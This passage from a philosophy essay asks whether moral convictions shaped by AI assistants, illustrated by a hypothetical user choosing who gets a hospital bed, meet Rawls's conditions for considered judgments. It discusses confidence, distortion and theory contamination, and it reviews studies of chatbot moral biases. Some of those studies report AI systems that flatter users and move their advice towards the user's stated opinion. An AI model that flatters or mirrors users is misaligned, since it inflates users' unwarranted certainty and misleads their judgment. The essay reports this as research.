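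Ana's verdict may well fail the stability condition, which depends on more than the moment of judging. Thoughtful people disagree about life-years, and she was undecided herself a year ago. But a nurse's judgment in favour of lotteries would then fail too, whoever or whatever influenced her. An assistant can also help a judgment meet the condition. Suppose ten competent judges are split five to five over the life-years rule, and then three of the opponents use Ana's assistant and change their minds, making the split eight to two in favour. Rawls does not say how much agreement is enough, but eight to two is much closer to it, and all the new agreement comes from one source.

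The same difficulty affects Rawls's hope, later in the paper, that individual leanings would cancel out once principles had to fit many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. Leanings cancel out only if they differ from person to person. A leaning that thousands of people have acquired from the same assistant will remain, and it will look like part of their shared moral sense.

Rawls dismissed the history of a judgment, writing that "questions about the actual causes, while interesting, are irrelevant". He allowed that a considered judgment might come from an emotional attitude with psychological or sociological causes. For him, all that mattered was whether consciously applying a set of principles would yield the same judgments. Taken alone, this passage would settle the matter in Ana's favour.

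Other parts of the same paper do give causes a role. Rawls excluded judgments made from fear or partiality because both are recognised obstacles to justice, and both are causes. He also thought that when people compare a judgment with a principle and decide the judgment was wrong, it is desirable, though not essential, to find out what led to the mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias. Anyone who showed that an assistant's steady framing obstructs moral judgment as fear does could add it to the obstacles Rawls recognised. Whether such framing does obstruct judgment in this way depends on what he meant by "without distortion".

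### Verdicts worked out from a framework

Rawls's seventh condition was that a considered judgment be intuitive, by which he meant only that it not result from "a systematic and conscious use of ethical principles". A judgment that does result from such use cannot fairly test the principles used to reach it. An intuitive judgment could still follow a thorough inquiry into the facts, reflection on the effects of each option, and even the use of a common-sense rule, such as that people ought to keep their promises.

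Suppose Ana judges 20 pairs of patients by adding up the life-years and choosing the larger total. A life-years principle will then match all 20 verdicts. This would strongly support the principle if she had judged each pair without it in mind, but because she used it, the match shows only that she added correctly. The 1951 condition excludes all 20 verdicts, so it does rule out judgments that a person makes by deliberately applying a framework an assistant taught her.

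After some months Ana may stop adding anything up, because the patient with more years ahead simply looks like the one to treat. Rawls's condition applies only "so far as this may be evidenced by introspection", and when Ana introspects she finds no calculation. Her verdict now counts as intuitive, although the framework influences her more deeply than when she was doing the sums. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues raises the same problem. Two weeks after their discussions, some participants may have remembered the assistant's way of reasoning and consciously applied it to the dilemmas, and the condition would exclude their verdicts. Others may have absorbed it so well that they no longer noticed it, and their verdicts would be admitted.

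The condition also does not exclude what Ana picked up only from framings and examples, since these gave her no principle to apply. Rawls exempts common-sense rules too, which he describes as maxims that record the results of applying principles to a frequent type of case. "Give the bed to the patient with more years to live" could be such a maxim, so even when Ana follows it deliberately, it is hard to say whether she is using a principle or only a rule.

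The condition can also exclude people who have never used an AI system. A philosopher who spent 20 years working out her own utilitarianism, and now applies it to every case, fails for the same reason as Ana. Rawls included the condition to avoid circularity, and for that purpose it does not matter whether a person got a principle from a chatbot, a book or her own thought.

As Harvard University's handout points out, Rawls dropped the requirement in later versions. Under the 1971 list, Ana can include even the verdicts she reached by addition. Some philosophers still want something like the old condition. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* proposes using public opinion as a source of judgments about cases, on the grounds that it is less tainted by commitments to principles than philosophers' opinion is. This is a sensible way to avoid fitting a theory to the judgments of its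 own adherents, but its advantage will shrink if many people pick up a moral framework from the AI assistants they use.

### Confidence without better grounds

Confidence is the only condition on the 1971 list that Ana would have failed a year ago. Rawls had already required in 1951 that a judgment feel certain to the person who makes it. He called this feeling certitude to distinguish it from certainty, which is a logical relation between a claim and the evidence for it. It seemed more useful to him to study judgments that people feel are correct than judgments that seem wrong or confused even to those who make them. By 1974 he also held that a person should revise her judgments only with conviction and confidence.

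An assistant can lower Ana's certitude, as well as raise it, without giving her any more evidence. The psychologist Daniel Effron has found that people judge a wrongful act less unethical after reading about it several times, apparently because it provokes a weaker emotional reaction. Repetition is no reason to think better of the act. Effron measured how wrong the acts seemed to people, not how sure they were, but the two are probably connected. Ana has read dozens of cases in which an older patient loses the bed. If each one disturbs her a little less, her sense that this is unfair may become too hesitant to count as a considered judgment.

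Flattery affects confidence more directly. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI system became more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than people who used one that did not flatter them. A flattering assistant can make a user surer of whatever she already thinks, even if it has no moral leaning of its own. Two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could therefore both come away more certain.

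Flattery from an AI assistant makes confidence less useful as a filter. Suppose a person makes 100 moral judgments, of which 50 are correct and 50 mistaken. She is confident in 30 of the correct ones and 15 of the mistaken ones, so a third of the judgments that pass the filter are mistaken. A flattering assistant then makes her confident in 15 more of each kind. Now 45 correct and 30 mistaken judgments pass, and the mistaken share has risen from 33 to 40 percent. The example assumes that moral judgments can be correct or mistaken and that flattery affects both kinds equally. Her confidence is still some evidence that a judgment is correct, but weaker evidence than before.

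### Whether to discard hesitant judgments

Some philosophers would drop the confidence constraint for reasons unrelated to AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz argued that if the aim is to describe a person's moral capacity, leaving out some of the judgments it produces seems self-defeating. A person will probably give up her hesitant judgments during reflection, but that is no reason to exclude them beforehand.

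Knight supports this with an example. Two principles, P and Q, each imply a verdict on the same ten cases. He accepts all ten of P's verdicts, though with little confidence. He accepts one of Q's verdicts with complete confidence and has no confidence in the other nine. If he first discards his hesitant judgments, Q fits better, because only Q matches the judgment he has left. Yet P does better in nine of the ten cases. Knight grants that his one firm conviction might outweigh the ten weak ones, but he finds it "bizarre" to treat the ten as though they did not count at all. If the firm conviction had a weight of 1 and each weak one a weight of 0.2, P would win by 2 to 1. At a weight of 0.05 each, P would lose by 0.5 to 1. A person can discover which of these is closer to the truth only if she includes the weak judgments.

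Discarding judgments held with little confidence may also do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who is still somewhat drawn to equality and liberty, though without much confidence or a clear idea of what they involve. The constraint would exclude the judgments most likely to correct him, though with some reflection he might have found principles that support them. Ana could lose judgments in a similar way. If she has a faint sense that the life-years rule is unfair to disabled patients, a year of conversations that never touched on disability would give her no chance to become more confident in it.

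Both philosophers treat a person's confidence as given. If an assistant can change it, a fixed cutoff creates a further problem. In an invented example, Ana has ten judgments about intensive care, five that favour treating patients equally and five that favour saving the most life-years. A confidence of 1 means she is certain of a judgment, and 0.50 means she is undecided. She admits a judgment to her starting data if her confidence in it is at least 0.70. Exposure to the assistant lowers her confidence in each equal-treatment judgment by 0.05 and raises it in each life-years judgment by 0.10.

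| Judgments | Before exposure | Admitted | After exposure | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.65, 0.60 | 3 | 0.75, 0.71, 0.67, 0.60, 0.55 | 2 |
| Life-years | 0.75, 0.65, 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 | 1 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.72, 0.68, 0.65 | 3 |

At first, three equal-treatment judgments and one life-years judgment are above the cutoff. Afterwards, one equal-treatment judgment has fallen below it and two life-years judgments have risen above it, so the equal-treatment judgments are outnumbered 3 to 2. No confidence has fallen below 0.50, so Ana would still give the same ten verdicts. A study that recorded only her verdicts would find that the assistant had no effect, even though most of the judgments from which she builds her principles would now be life-years judgments.

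Dropping the cutoff, as Knight proposes, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose we count every judgment and, crudely, weight each by how far it stands above 0.50. The total weight of the equal-treatment judgments then falls from 1.03 before exposure to 0.78 after it, while that of the life-years judgments rises from 0.65 to 1.15. Equal treatment's share of the total weight falls from 61 percent to 40 percent, whereas with the cutoff its share of the admitted judgments fell from 75 percent to 40 percent. The cutoff therefore exaggerates the shift in this example, but equal treatment loses its majority with or without it. Knight gives no such formula and leaves the weighing to the individual, whose sense of what weighs most may also have changed.

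The objections to the constraint are sound, and the possibility of AI influence strengthens them, since a slight influence near the cutoff can decide whether a judgment counts at all. But the objections do not show that the remaining weights are trustworthy. For that, Knight relies on other safeguards. He would have each person consider other people's views and seek out experiences that offset the biases of her upbringing. His example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. For Ana, the equivalent might be spending time with older patients. Unlike Rawls's conditions, this requirement takes account of a person's history, although she can offset only the biases she has some reason to suspect.

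### Stability under reflection

Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, keeps Rawls's filters but explains them in a way that makes confidence less important in itself. He thinks the main merit of a considered judgment is its stability under reflection. A judgment someone makes in a fright counts only if she still stands by it once she has calmed down. On this account, hesitation would matter mainly as a sign that a judgment may not last. Ana's judgment at 0.67 might hold up better against objections than one at 0.85.

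This partly answers Raz and Knight. If hesitation is only a sign of instability, Ana can set a hesitant judgment aside and restore it once it proves stable. Treating hesitation this way also gives her a reason to examine her confident judgments, which Rawls's constraint does not. Lenman says that people who learn that they judge a question differently depending on its context or framing need to reflect on that before they settle on a view. If Ana prefers the younger patient when the two are described by their total life-years, and the older one when they are described by how sick they are, neither verdict is stable yet, however sure she feels each time.

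Lenman also thinks that moral judgments must often survive knowledge of where they came from. People probably care so much about children because humans are mammals that have few offspring and raise them with great care. His own concern for children easily survives this explanation. But suppose he felt uneasy that a friend often cycles to work, and then learned that a hypnotist had conditioned him to feel disgust at any sentence containing the word "often". He would surely drop the judgment, or at least stop endorsing it. Both feelings have causes that do not depend on their being correct. The difference is that he can still endorse his concern for children once he knows its cause.

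If Ana learned that her assistant had leaned towards life-years all along, she might realize that she had been repeating its view, or she might look at the reasons again and find them good. Lenman's view has the advantage that she can learn from an assistant and still have a reason to ask where the lesson came from.

Two difficulties remain. The first is that reflection takes time and effort, and a judgment that has merely persisted is easy to mistake for one that has been reflected on. The shifts that Lyu and colleagues measured lasted two weeks, but a judgment that nobody questioned in that time has not been tested. Nor is it enough for a judgment to persist after a single piece of news, since telling people that their writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions. The second difficulty is deeper, because reflecting on a judgment, for Lenman, means considering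 it in light of one's other judgments, especially the stable ones. If a year of conversations has shifted a whole group of Ana's judgments together, each will support the others when she examines it, and the group may be stable because it came from one source.

### A ban on unjustified judgments

Someone could exclude bad judgments directly instead of relying on signs such as calm or confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a rule an epistemic constraint. The rule is appealing because a person can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well, feel entirely confident, and still be grossly mistaken. A modest version excludes judgments that are inconsistent or rest on factual errors, much as Knight does. A stricter version, which the encyclopedia associates with Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, excludes every unjustified belief. The philosopher Gerald Gaus similarly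 describes clearly unjustified beliefs as liabilities.

Lenman sets out Kelly and McGrath's argument in order to reply to it. They claim that reflective equilibrium has no unique result, because where a person ends up depends on the judgments she starts with. The method therefore deserves no trust unless we have a reason from outside it to think those judgments fairly credible. They conclude that reflective equilibrium is not enough for moral inquiry, and that we must have some other way of making contact with moral reality, in which case we may not need the method.

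Even some supporters of reflective equilibrium accept the first step. Michael DePaul, who defends it as the only rational way to proceed, concedes that someone with strange enough starting beliefs and ways of resolving conflicts could end up "accepting just about anything" (quoted by Harvard University). If an AI assistant supplies many of a person's starting judgments, this becomes a practical possibility.

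Most defenders nevertheless reject the ban, because it would settle at the start what the method is supposed to work out. What counts as justification is itself a philosophical question, and they think a person should answer it using all the relevant theories. This reply has some force in Ana's case. To apply the ban, she would have to know whether her belief in the life-years rule is justified. She can cite the assistant's argument for it, but to judge that argument she would have to test it on further cases and compare it with the arguments for lotteries and for treating the sickest first. By then she would be well into the process the ban was meant to precede. Declaring the belief unjustified because of its source would not spare her this work, since she would need a theory of which sources undermine a belief, and that theory would need support too.

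Norman Daniels gave a different answer to the demand for credible starting points. According to Harvard University's handout, he denied that considered judgments are like reports of observations. Whether to trust a reported bird sighting depends largely on conditions such as light and distance, but someone who makes a moral judgment can usually give reasons for it when asked. Daniels also thought it premature to demand proof that moral judgments are reliable before anyone has a clearer idea of what moral facts might be. His answer suits the part of Ana's conviction that rests on an argument. It helps less with whatever she absorbed from framings and examples, because the reasons she gives may not be what moved her.

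Lenman replies that Kelly and McGrath assume a strong form of moral realism, on which moral inquiry aims to discover facts independent of us. He sees it instead as a practical project in which people look for standards they can all accept and live by. Following Bernard Williams, he argues that the starting judgments for such a project have to be ours, but need not be correct in some ultimate sense. This removes the demand for independent proof of their accuracy, but Ana's conviction is a difficult case for his view. She sincerely endorses the life-years rule, so in one sense it is hers. Yet if an assistant with the opposite leaning would have left her just as sincerely in favour of a lottery, it is unclear how much the rule reflects what she cares about.

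The modest constraint is worth keeping, since reasoning from a false survival rate helps nobody. The drawback of rejecting the ambitious constraint is that Ana will judge the theories that might discredit her conviction partly by how well they fit what she already believes.

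## Three meanings of distortion

Rawls gave examples of what distorts judgment, such as fear and self-interest, but did not define distortion. There are at least three accounts of what it could mean. On the conditions account, a judgment is distorted if something interferes with the person while she is judging. On the history account, it is distorted if its cause has nothing to do with whether it is correct. On the capacity account, it is distorted if something has damaged her ability to notice what matters.

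Familiar examples of distortion tend to fit all three accounts. Suppose a man votes to close a homeless shelter because he is afraid of the residents. His fear puts him in a bad state to judge, would have produced the same vote whatever the merits, and stops him noticing what the residents need. An AI assistant's influence may fit one account and not another, so Ana's case depends on which account is right.

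The conditions account is the closest to Rawls's own lists. Its advantage is that a person can usually check for herself whether she is tired, frightened or about to profit, without settling any moral question first. But an assistant's influence may last longer than these conditions do. If Ana judged a case with the assistant's advice still on her screen, she could close the app and judge it again tomorrow. The participants in Lyu and colleagues' first study did roughly this when they judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later, and their judgments were still shifted.

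### Causes that have nothing to do with the merits

Debunking arguments, such as Peter Singer's 2005 argument about the trolley problem, rely on the history account. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push the large stranger off the bridge. Singer thinks this is because humans evolved strong emotional reactions to violence at close quarters, whereas nobody in the distant past could kill by pulling a lever. He thinks the age of a method of killing is morally irrelevant, so he gives the reaction against pushing no weight.

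His argument combines a factual claim about where the reaction came from with a moral claim about what is morally irrelevant. Someone who thinks it is worse to use a person's body to stop a trolley than to divert a danger could accept the factual claim and still say that the reaction responds to something important.

Sharon Street's 2006 argument covers far more of morality. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped people survive and reproduce. If there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, then either selection led us towards them, which Street considers a poor scientific explanation, or any match between our attitudes and those truths is a remarkable coincidence. She concludes that we should give up the idea of independent moral truths but keep making moral judgments. If she is right, a critic of Ana would have to argue that the cause of the life-years rule is unconnected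 with what Ana would value on reflection, rather than with independent truths.

Most people can trace some of their beliefs to an accident. Perhaps Ana uses her assistant only because it came with her phone, and a different phone would have led her to favour lotteries. Katia Vavova argues that discovering such an irrelevant influence does not by itself require a person to change her mind. She must do so if the discovery gives her good independent reason to think she is mistaken, meaning a reason that does not assume the disputed belief. Ana would have to set aside the life-years rule, along with anything she accepts only because of it, and ask how often people who form views in this way are wrong. She would have reason to lower her confidence if she had evidence that the assistant gives bad moral advice, but not merely because it came with her phone.

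### Naive and corrupted judges

The capacity account draws on Michael DePaul, who argues in *Balance and refinement* (1993) that moral inquiry depends on a person's ability to make sensitive moral judgments, as well as on arguments and coherent beliefs. He asks people to consider how their lives, and their experience of literature, film and theatre, have influenced this ability, and to try to ensure that it is neither naive nor corrupted. He had already named both faults in the title of a 1988 article, *Naivete and Corruption in Moral Inquiry*.

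A naive judge has seen too little. For example, someone who has never known a person with dementia may think of it as forgetting names, and have no idea what a daughter gives up to look after her father. A corrupted judge may have plenty of experience, but it has taught him to respond badly. Years of cruel comedy might leave a man able to see only the joke in humiliation. Both judges may have consistent beliefs, so each could reach reflective equilibrium without discovering the fault. More argument might not help the man, since an argument against humiliating people probably relies on a premise whose force he doesn't feel.

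If novels and films can improve moral judgment, as DePaul holds, then an AI assistant's framing or example is not suspect merely because it changes someone's mind without an argument. An assistant that described a 70-year-old patient's daily life might make Ana a better judge of who should get the bed.

The capacity account seems to require us to know what matters before we can say whether someone notices it. A supporter of the life-years rule could claim that Ana's judgment has improved, because she no longer attends to irrelevant things such as who has waited longest. To avoid this kind of circularity, Rawls refused to define competent judges by their principles. We can partly solve the problem by separating noticing a consideration from giving it weight. Even a firm supporter of the rule can agree that a competent judge should notice that it passes over disabled patients, and then decide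 whether this is an objection. If Ana no longer notices this, supporters and opponents of the rule both have some reason to think that her capacity has suffered.

### Four people and a hospital bed

Comparing Ana with three other people helps to distinguish the accounts. All four are calm, confident and well informed about the patients, and have nothing to gain.

Ben holds the life-years rule because a hypnotist drew it from a hat and implanted it. He remembers nothing of the session. Clara used to think of old patients mainly as people with few years left. Then she read a novel narrated by a 78-year-old man waiting for an operation, and she now thinks age should not decide who gets a bed. David belongs to a closed sect whose leaders teach whatever keeps the members obedient. He believes hospitals should treat fellow believers first, and he has never had a friend outside the sect.

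| Person | Conditions account | History account | Capacity account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (hypnosis) | Not distorted | Distorted | Probably not distorted |
| Clara (novel) | Not distorted | Depends on what in the novel changed her mind | Depends on whether she now notices more or less |
| David (sect) | Not distorted | Distorted | Distorted |
| Ana (assistant) | Not distorted | Depends on why the assistant leans as it does, and on how it persuaded her | Depends on what she still notices |

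None of the four cases counts as distortion on the conditions account. Treating the hypnotist's continuing influence on Ben as a bad condition would make the account depend on Ben's history, because that influence is only a lasting effect of what happened earlier. If Rawls's filter is meant to exclude Ben's judgment, "distortion" must mean more than a bad state at the moment of judging.

Ben's case also separates the history account from the capacity account. The hypnotist would have implanted any rule drawn from the hat, so the cause of Ben's conviction has nothing to do with the rule's merits. But the hypnotist may have bypassed Ben's capacity for judgment without damaging it. Ben may see that the rule disadvantages disabled patients and feel uneasy about it, even while the rule seems obvious to him.

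David's judgment is distorted on both accounts, but they differ about his other beliefs. His sect also teaches that stealing is wrong. Its leaders would have taught the opposite if that had served them, so this belief is as distorted as the one about hospitals on the history account. It may be sound on the capacity account, since David can see what a theft does to its victim. The capacity account seems to give the better answer, though a defender of the history account could say that David has since found better grounds for the belief in his own experience.

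Clara's case shows why an accidental cause isn't enough for distortion. An equally gifted novelist could have written about a patient of 30, and Clara might then have changed her mind in the other direction. But if she learned something true from the book about what old patients stand to lose, its effect was connected with the merits, as it would not be if the book worked only by making one old man charming. She may also have become a worse judge in one respect and a better one in another, for instance if she now thinks vividly about old patients and hardly at all about young ones.

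The two accounts can also disagree in the other direction. A nurse who has watched hundreds of patients die may become numb to suffering. Her numbness comes from long contact with exactly the facts that matter, but her capacity has still been damaged. Ana's year of conversations resembles the nurse's career and David's upbringing more than Ben's single session, because it may have affected how she approaches every case about beds. The capacity account is better suited to influence this broad, while the history account is better suited to a single conviction that someone can trace to a single source.

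### Theory contamination

Philosophers have a related worry about their own intuitions, usually called theory contamination, which Alvin Goldman and Joel Pust drew attention to in 1998. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, describes it as the danger that philosophers' preconceptions bias the same judgments about cases that are supposed to support the theory in question. If accepting a theory produces a judgment, the judgment cannot independently support that theory. Contamination can occur without the person knowing, so Rawls's old ban on the conscious use of principles does not prevent all of it.

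A simple model shows how much support Ana's principle loses. Suppose that if the life-years rule is correct, an uninfluenced person's verdict on a case agrees with it 80 percent of the time, and that if it is incorrect, her verdict agrees with it 50 percent of the time. Each agreeing verdict then favours the rule by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If the verdicts are independent, five of them favour it by 1.6 to the fifth power, which is about 10.5. Now suppose that the assistant's framework settles Ana's verdict in half of all cases, always in favour of the rule, and that she judges freely in the rest. Her chance of agreeing with the rule becomes

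$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9 \quad \text{if the rule is correct,}$$

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75 \quad \text{if it is not.}$$

Each agreeing verdict now favours the rule by a factor of only 1.2, and five together favour it by about 2.5. If the framework settles every case, the factor is 1, and agreeing verdicts don't support the rule, however many there are.

Ana's verdicts against the rule, unlike her verdicts for it, are as strong as evidence as an uninfluenced person's. An uninfluenced person disagrees with the rule 20 percent of the time if it is correct and 50 percent if it is not, so a disagreement multiplies the odds that the rule is correct by 0.4. Ana disagrees half as often in each case, 10 and 25 percent of the time, so the factor is still 0.4. This assumes that the framework only ever pushes her towards the rule. Where that is roughly true, her most valuable judgments about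 hospital beds are the ones that don't fit what the assistant taught her.

Contamination is a narrower fault than distortion. The theory behind a contaminated judgment may be correct, and the person may have accepted it for good reasons. The fault also depends on what someone uses the judgment to support. Ana cannot use her verdicts about beds as evidence for the life-years rule, but that does not count against her judgment that doctors should not lie to patients, if the framework did not influence it.

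The charge is also easy to make. The philosopher Robert Cummins thinks philosophical intuitions most plausibly come from tacit and probably inaccurate theories, so anyone can explain away an opponent's intuitions by blaming a bad implicit theory. Ana and a defender of lotteries could each say this about the other. But Ana's critic has better evidence than usual, because the transcripts of her conversations would show the framework and when she first encountered it.

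Cummins goes much further and argues that we should not trust such intuitions at all unless we can calibrate them, as Galileo's contemporaries could check a telescope by pointing it at objects they already knew. He requires a check that does not itself need checking. Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail this standard, since an optician who tests someone's eyes relies on her own. So it would be unfair to exclude Ana's conviction merely because she can't confirm it by a method that is itself beyond doubt, and her critic needs a more specific argument.

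### The argument for exclusion

The most direct argument that Ana's conviction is not a considered judgment has four premises:

1. Exposure to the assistant explains her judgment.
2. Exposure would have produced the judgment whether or not it was correct.
3. If exposure explains a judgment in this way, the judgment is distorted.
4. Distorted judgments are not considered judgments.

The first premise requires the assistant to have done more than contribute to Ana's conviction. Group averages cannot show what happened to Ana, so her critic must point to her hesitation a year ago and to what she and the assistant discussed. But she also spent that year volunteering at a hospital, and what she saw there may explain part of her conviction. If so, the argument applies at most to the confidence that the assistant added.

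"Distorted" has to mean the same thing in the third and fourth premises. On the conditions account, the fourth premise follows from Rawls's definition, but the third is false, since Ana judges in excellent conditions. On the history account, the third premise is true almost by definition, but the fourth is controversial, because Rawls called the causes of a judgment irrelevant. Someone who switches meanings between the premises will find both obvious, but the argument is then invalid.

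Rawls excludes frightened judgments because fear would have produced them whether or not they fit the person's sense of justice. The best repair applies the same reason to any cause that would have produced a judgment regardless of its merits, even if that cause is no longer at work when the person judges. This seems a fair extension of Rawls's view, although it could exclude many convictions that people owe to an ordinary upbringing. It also makes the argument depend almost entirely on the second premise.

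On the capacity account, the critic would instead have to show that the conversations made Ana worse at noticing what matters in these cases. Even a reliable assistant could have this effect, by giving accurate advice on a narrow range of cases. If the critic succeeded, his argument would also cast doubt on her verdicts about cases the assistant never mentioned.

The second premise is hard to interpret. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles, if correct, could not have been incorrect, and then it is unclear what it means to ask what the assistant would have done if the life-years rule had been wrong. A better reading concerns many moral questions at once. Let *C* mean that exposure leaves someone committed to a claim *p*. The premise is then

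$$P(C \mid p) = P(C \mid \text{not } p)$$

In other words, exposure is as likely to make people believe a false moral claim as a true one. In that case, by the condition that Brun reports, a commitment is no evidence at all. This premise is strong, because it would be false of an assistant that was often wrong but still made people somewhat more likely to believe truths than falsehoods. It may also be false if the assistant persuaded Ana by giving her good reasons.

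### Biases in the assistants' own verdicts

Critics can support the second premise with evidence that chat assistants respond to morally irrelevant features of a question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people. Its first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than the participants. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this held whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so the models were not simply following rules.

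Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, confirmed this omission bias and found that most models were also biased towards answering "no". A model might answer "no" both when someone asks whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when he asks whether to stay. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in dilemmas based on Reddit posts, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. It also reports that the models chose an altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it required none. People chose it about half the time in either case.

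In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained as a chat assistant showed them, but the version that had only learned from text and the version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. They conclude that the biases probably come from training models to behave as companies and users think a chatbot should. This fits the history account quite well, because people may approve of a cautious answer for reasons largely unrelated to whether it is right. However, omission bias is less clearly a fault than the bias towards "no", since some moral theories treat causing harm as worse than allowing it.

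Cheung and colleagues tested models from 2024. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer ones on 20 dilemmas, with about 1.35 million requests, and tried to separate a model's moral stance from its habits of answering. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model endorses the option with the better consequences when "yes" expresses that choice, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

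$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here *z* estimates the model's stance and *b* the effect of the word "yes" or "no". If a model endorses the option with better consequences 30 percent of the time when that requires saying yes and 90 percent when it requires saying no, *z* is 0.2 and *b* is −0.6. The model leans slightly towards the better consequences and heavily towards saying no.

Huang found at least one such bias in every configuration he tested, but the biases differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a total bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias on the usual test but favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when the answers were labelled A and B. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where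 it had a firm stance. When models answered in their own words, 97.5 percent of answers committed to one side, and these closely matched the stances Huang had measured on rating scales.

This last result makes the bias towards "no" a weak argument against Ana, because her assistant talked with her at length and seldom had to choose between two words. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) similarly found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". This is alarming for researchers who use such questions but matters less in conversation. However, if an assistant's stance is stable but wrong, it will mislead its users in the same direction every time.

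Differences between models are more troubling for Ana. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models for advice on trolley cases 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5 percent of its answers and o1-mini in 99.2 percent. GPT-4o never advised pushing the man off the footbridge, while o1-mini did in 40.1 percent of its answers. Both models are now old, but someone who used ChatGPT at the time could have received quite different moral advice depending on which one answered.

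Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) came closer to Ana's situation in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, which simulated 48,000 conversations of up to five turns. A scripted user asked four models for advice on 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, giving one reason for an act and one against it. The researchers varied the order of the reasons, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user stated an opinion, and whether he added something new. Another model rated the advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"), and its ratings exactly matched human ratings 86 percent of the time.

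None of the four models passed every part of the test. All of them ignored irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather, and most responded well to relevant new facts. But swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the advice in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the reasons came in separate messages, the later one tended to count for more. Putting both reasons in one message instead of two reversed the advice in 10 to 24 percent of cases. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 also moved towards the user's stated opinion, by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift towards the user's opinion, but in dilemmas about AI agents it also hardly responded to good new reasons in favour of acting.

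Tennant and colleagues compare a model that changes its verdict in this way to one that claims 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. This is a fair criticism of the model's reasoning, but it does not establish the second premise. Suppose each dilemma has one right answer, and all advice is either for or against the act. Whenever reversing the order switches the advice, one of the two answers is right and the other wrong. At the highest switching rate, 22.3 percent, a model's accuracy averaged over both orders could therefore be anywhere from about 11 to 89 percent. The second premise requires the model to be no better than chance, which consistency tests cannot show.

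### Unreliable advice and reliable users

Users might do better than chance even if their assistant did not. Dolan quotes Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the study on omission bias, as saying that it did not examine how people react to the biased advice. The second premise is about how exposure affects people, which depends on what they do with the advice as well as on its quality.

Suppose an assistant takes a side on 100 moral questions and is right on 50. A careful user comes to agree with it on 40 of the questions it gets right but only 10 of those it gets wrong, because its bad advice often conflicts with things she knows. Of the 50 convictions she acquires, 80 percent are correct. Some of the assistant's faults might even help her. For example, if its advice changes with the order in which she mentions things, its errors may partly cancel out over a year.

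A person can also use a reliable assistant in unreliable ways. If she always states her opinion first, an assistant that tends to agree with users will give part of that opinion back to her as advice. If she asks only about patients of very different ages, good answers may still leave her with a bad general rule.

Existing experiments suggest that people are not very selective about the moral advice they accept. Krügel and colleagues' participants followed whichever answer they read, and in the first study by Lyu and colleagues, the two assistants shifted their users by almost equal amounts towards opposing theories. If people mainly accepted good advice, we would expect one assistant to have shifted its users more than the other. These results support the second premise better than any bias in the models does.

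The support is still limited, because these were hard dilemmas, on which people have few firm judgments to help them resist persuasion, and each theory may be right about something. A more direct experiment would use moral questions whose answers are hardly disputed, and have some assistants argue for the right answer and others for the wrong one. If users moved equally far in both directions, the second premise would be true of those users at least. If they moved further towards the right answers, their new convictions would still be some evidence of what is right, even if the assistant's own judgment were poor.

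## Being convinced, deferring and hearing one side

Ana could object that her assistant gave her reasons, and that being persuaded by good reasons doesn't distort a person's judgment, whoever supplies them. A nurse might have told her that the same bed would give one patient 40 years and another 12, and nobody would disqualify her judgment for that reason. A good reason is connected with the merits of a conclusion, as the history account requires. Responding to reasons is also part of exercising a moral capacity.

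The objection depends on two assumptions, either of which may be false. The first is that Ana was convinced by the reasons, not by the assistant's endorsement of the conclusion. The second is that someone who responds well to each reason she hears will reach the conclusion that the full set of reasons supports.

### Convinced, deferring or bypassed

A person is convinced if she weighs the reasons for a claim and changes her mind because she finds them good. She defers if she accepts the claim because of who or what made it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives an everyday example of each. Most people defer when a physicist tells them that there are more than four phases of matter, because they cannot check. But someone buying a bike for a flat ride to work can be convinced by a friend who points out that a downhill mountain bike would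 be slow and uncomfortable. He can see this for himself, even if he thinks little of the friend's taste in bikes.

An influence bypasses a person if it changes her judgment without going through her reasoning. The philosopher Alfred Mele uses "bypass" for influences that go around someone's capacities for controlling her own mental life. Ben, whose hypnotist implanted the life-years rule, is a clear case. He did not weigh reasons for the rule, and he did not accept it on the hypnotist's word, since he does not remember a hypnotist.

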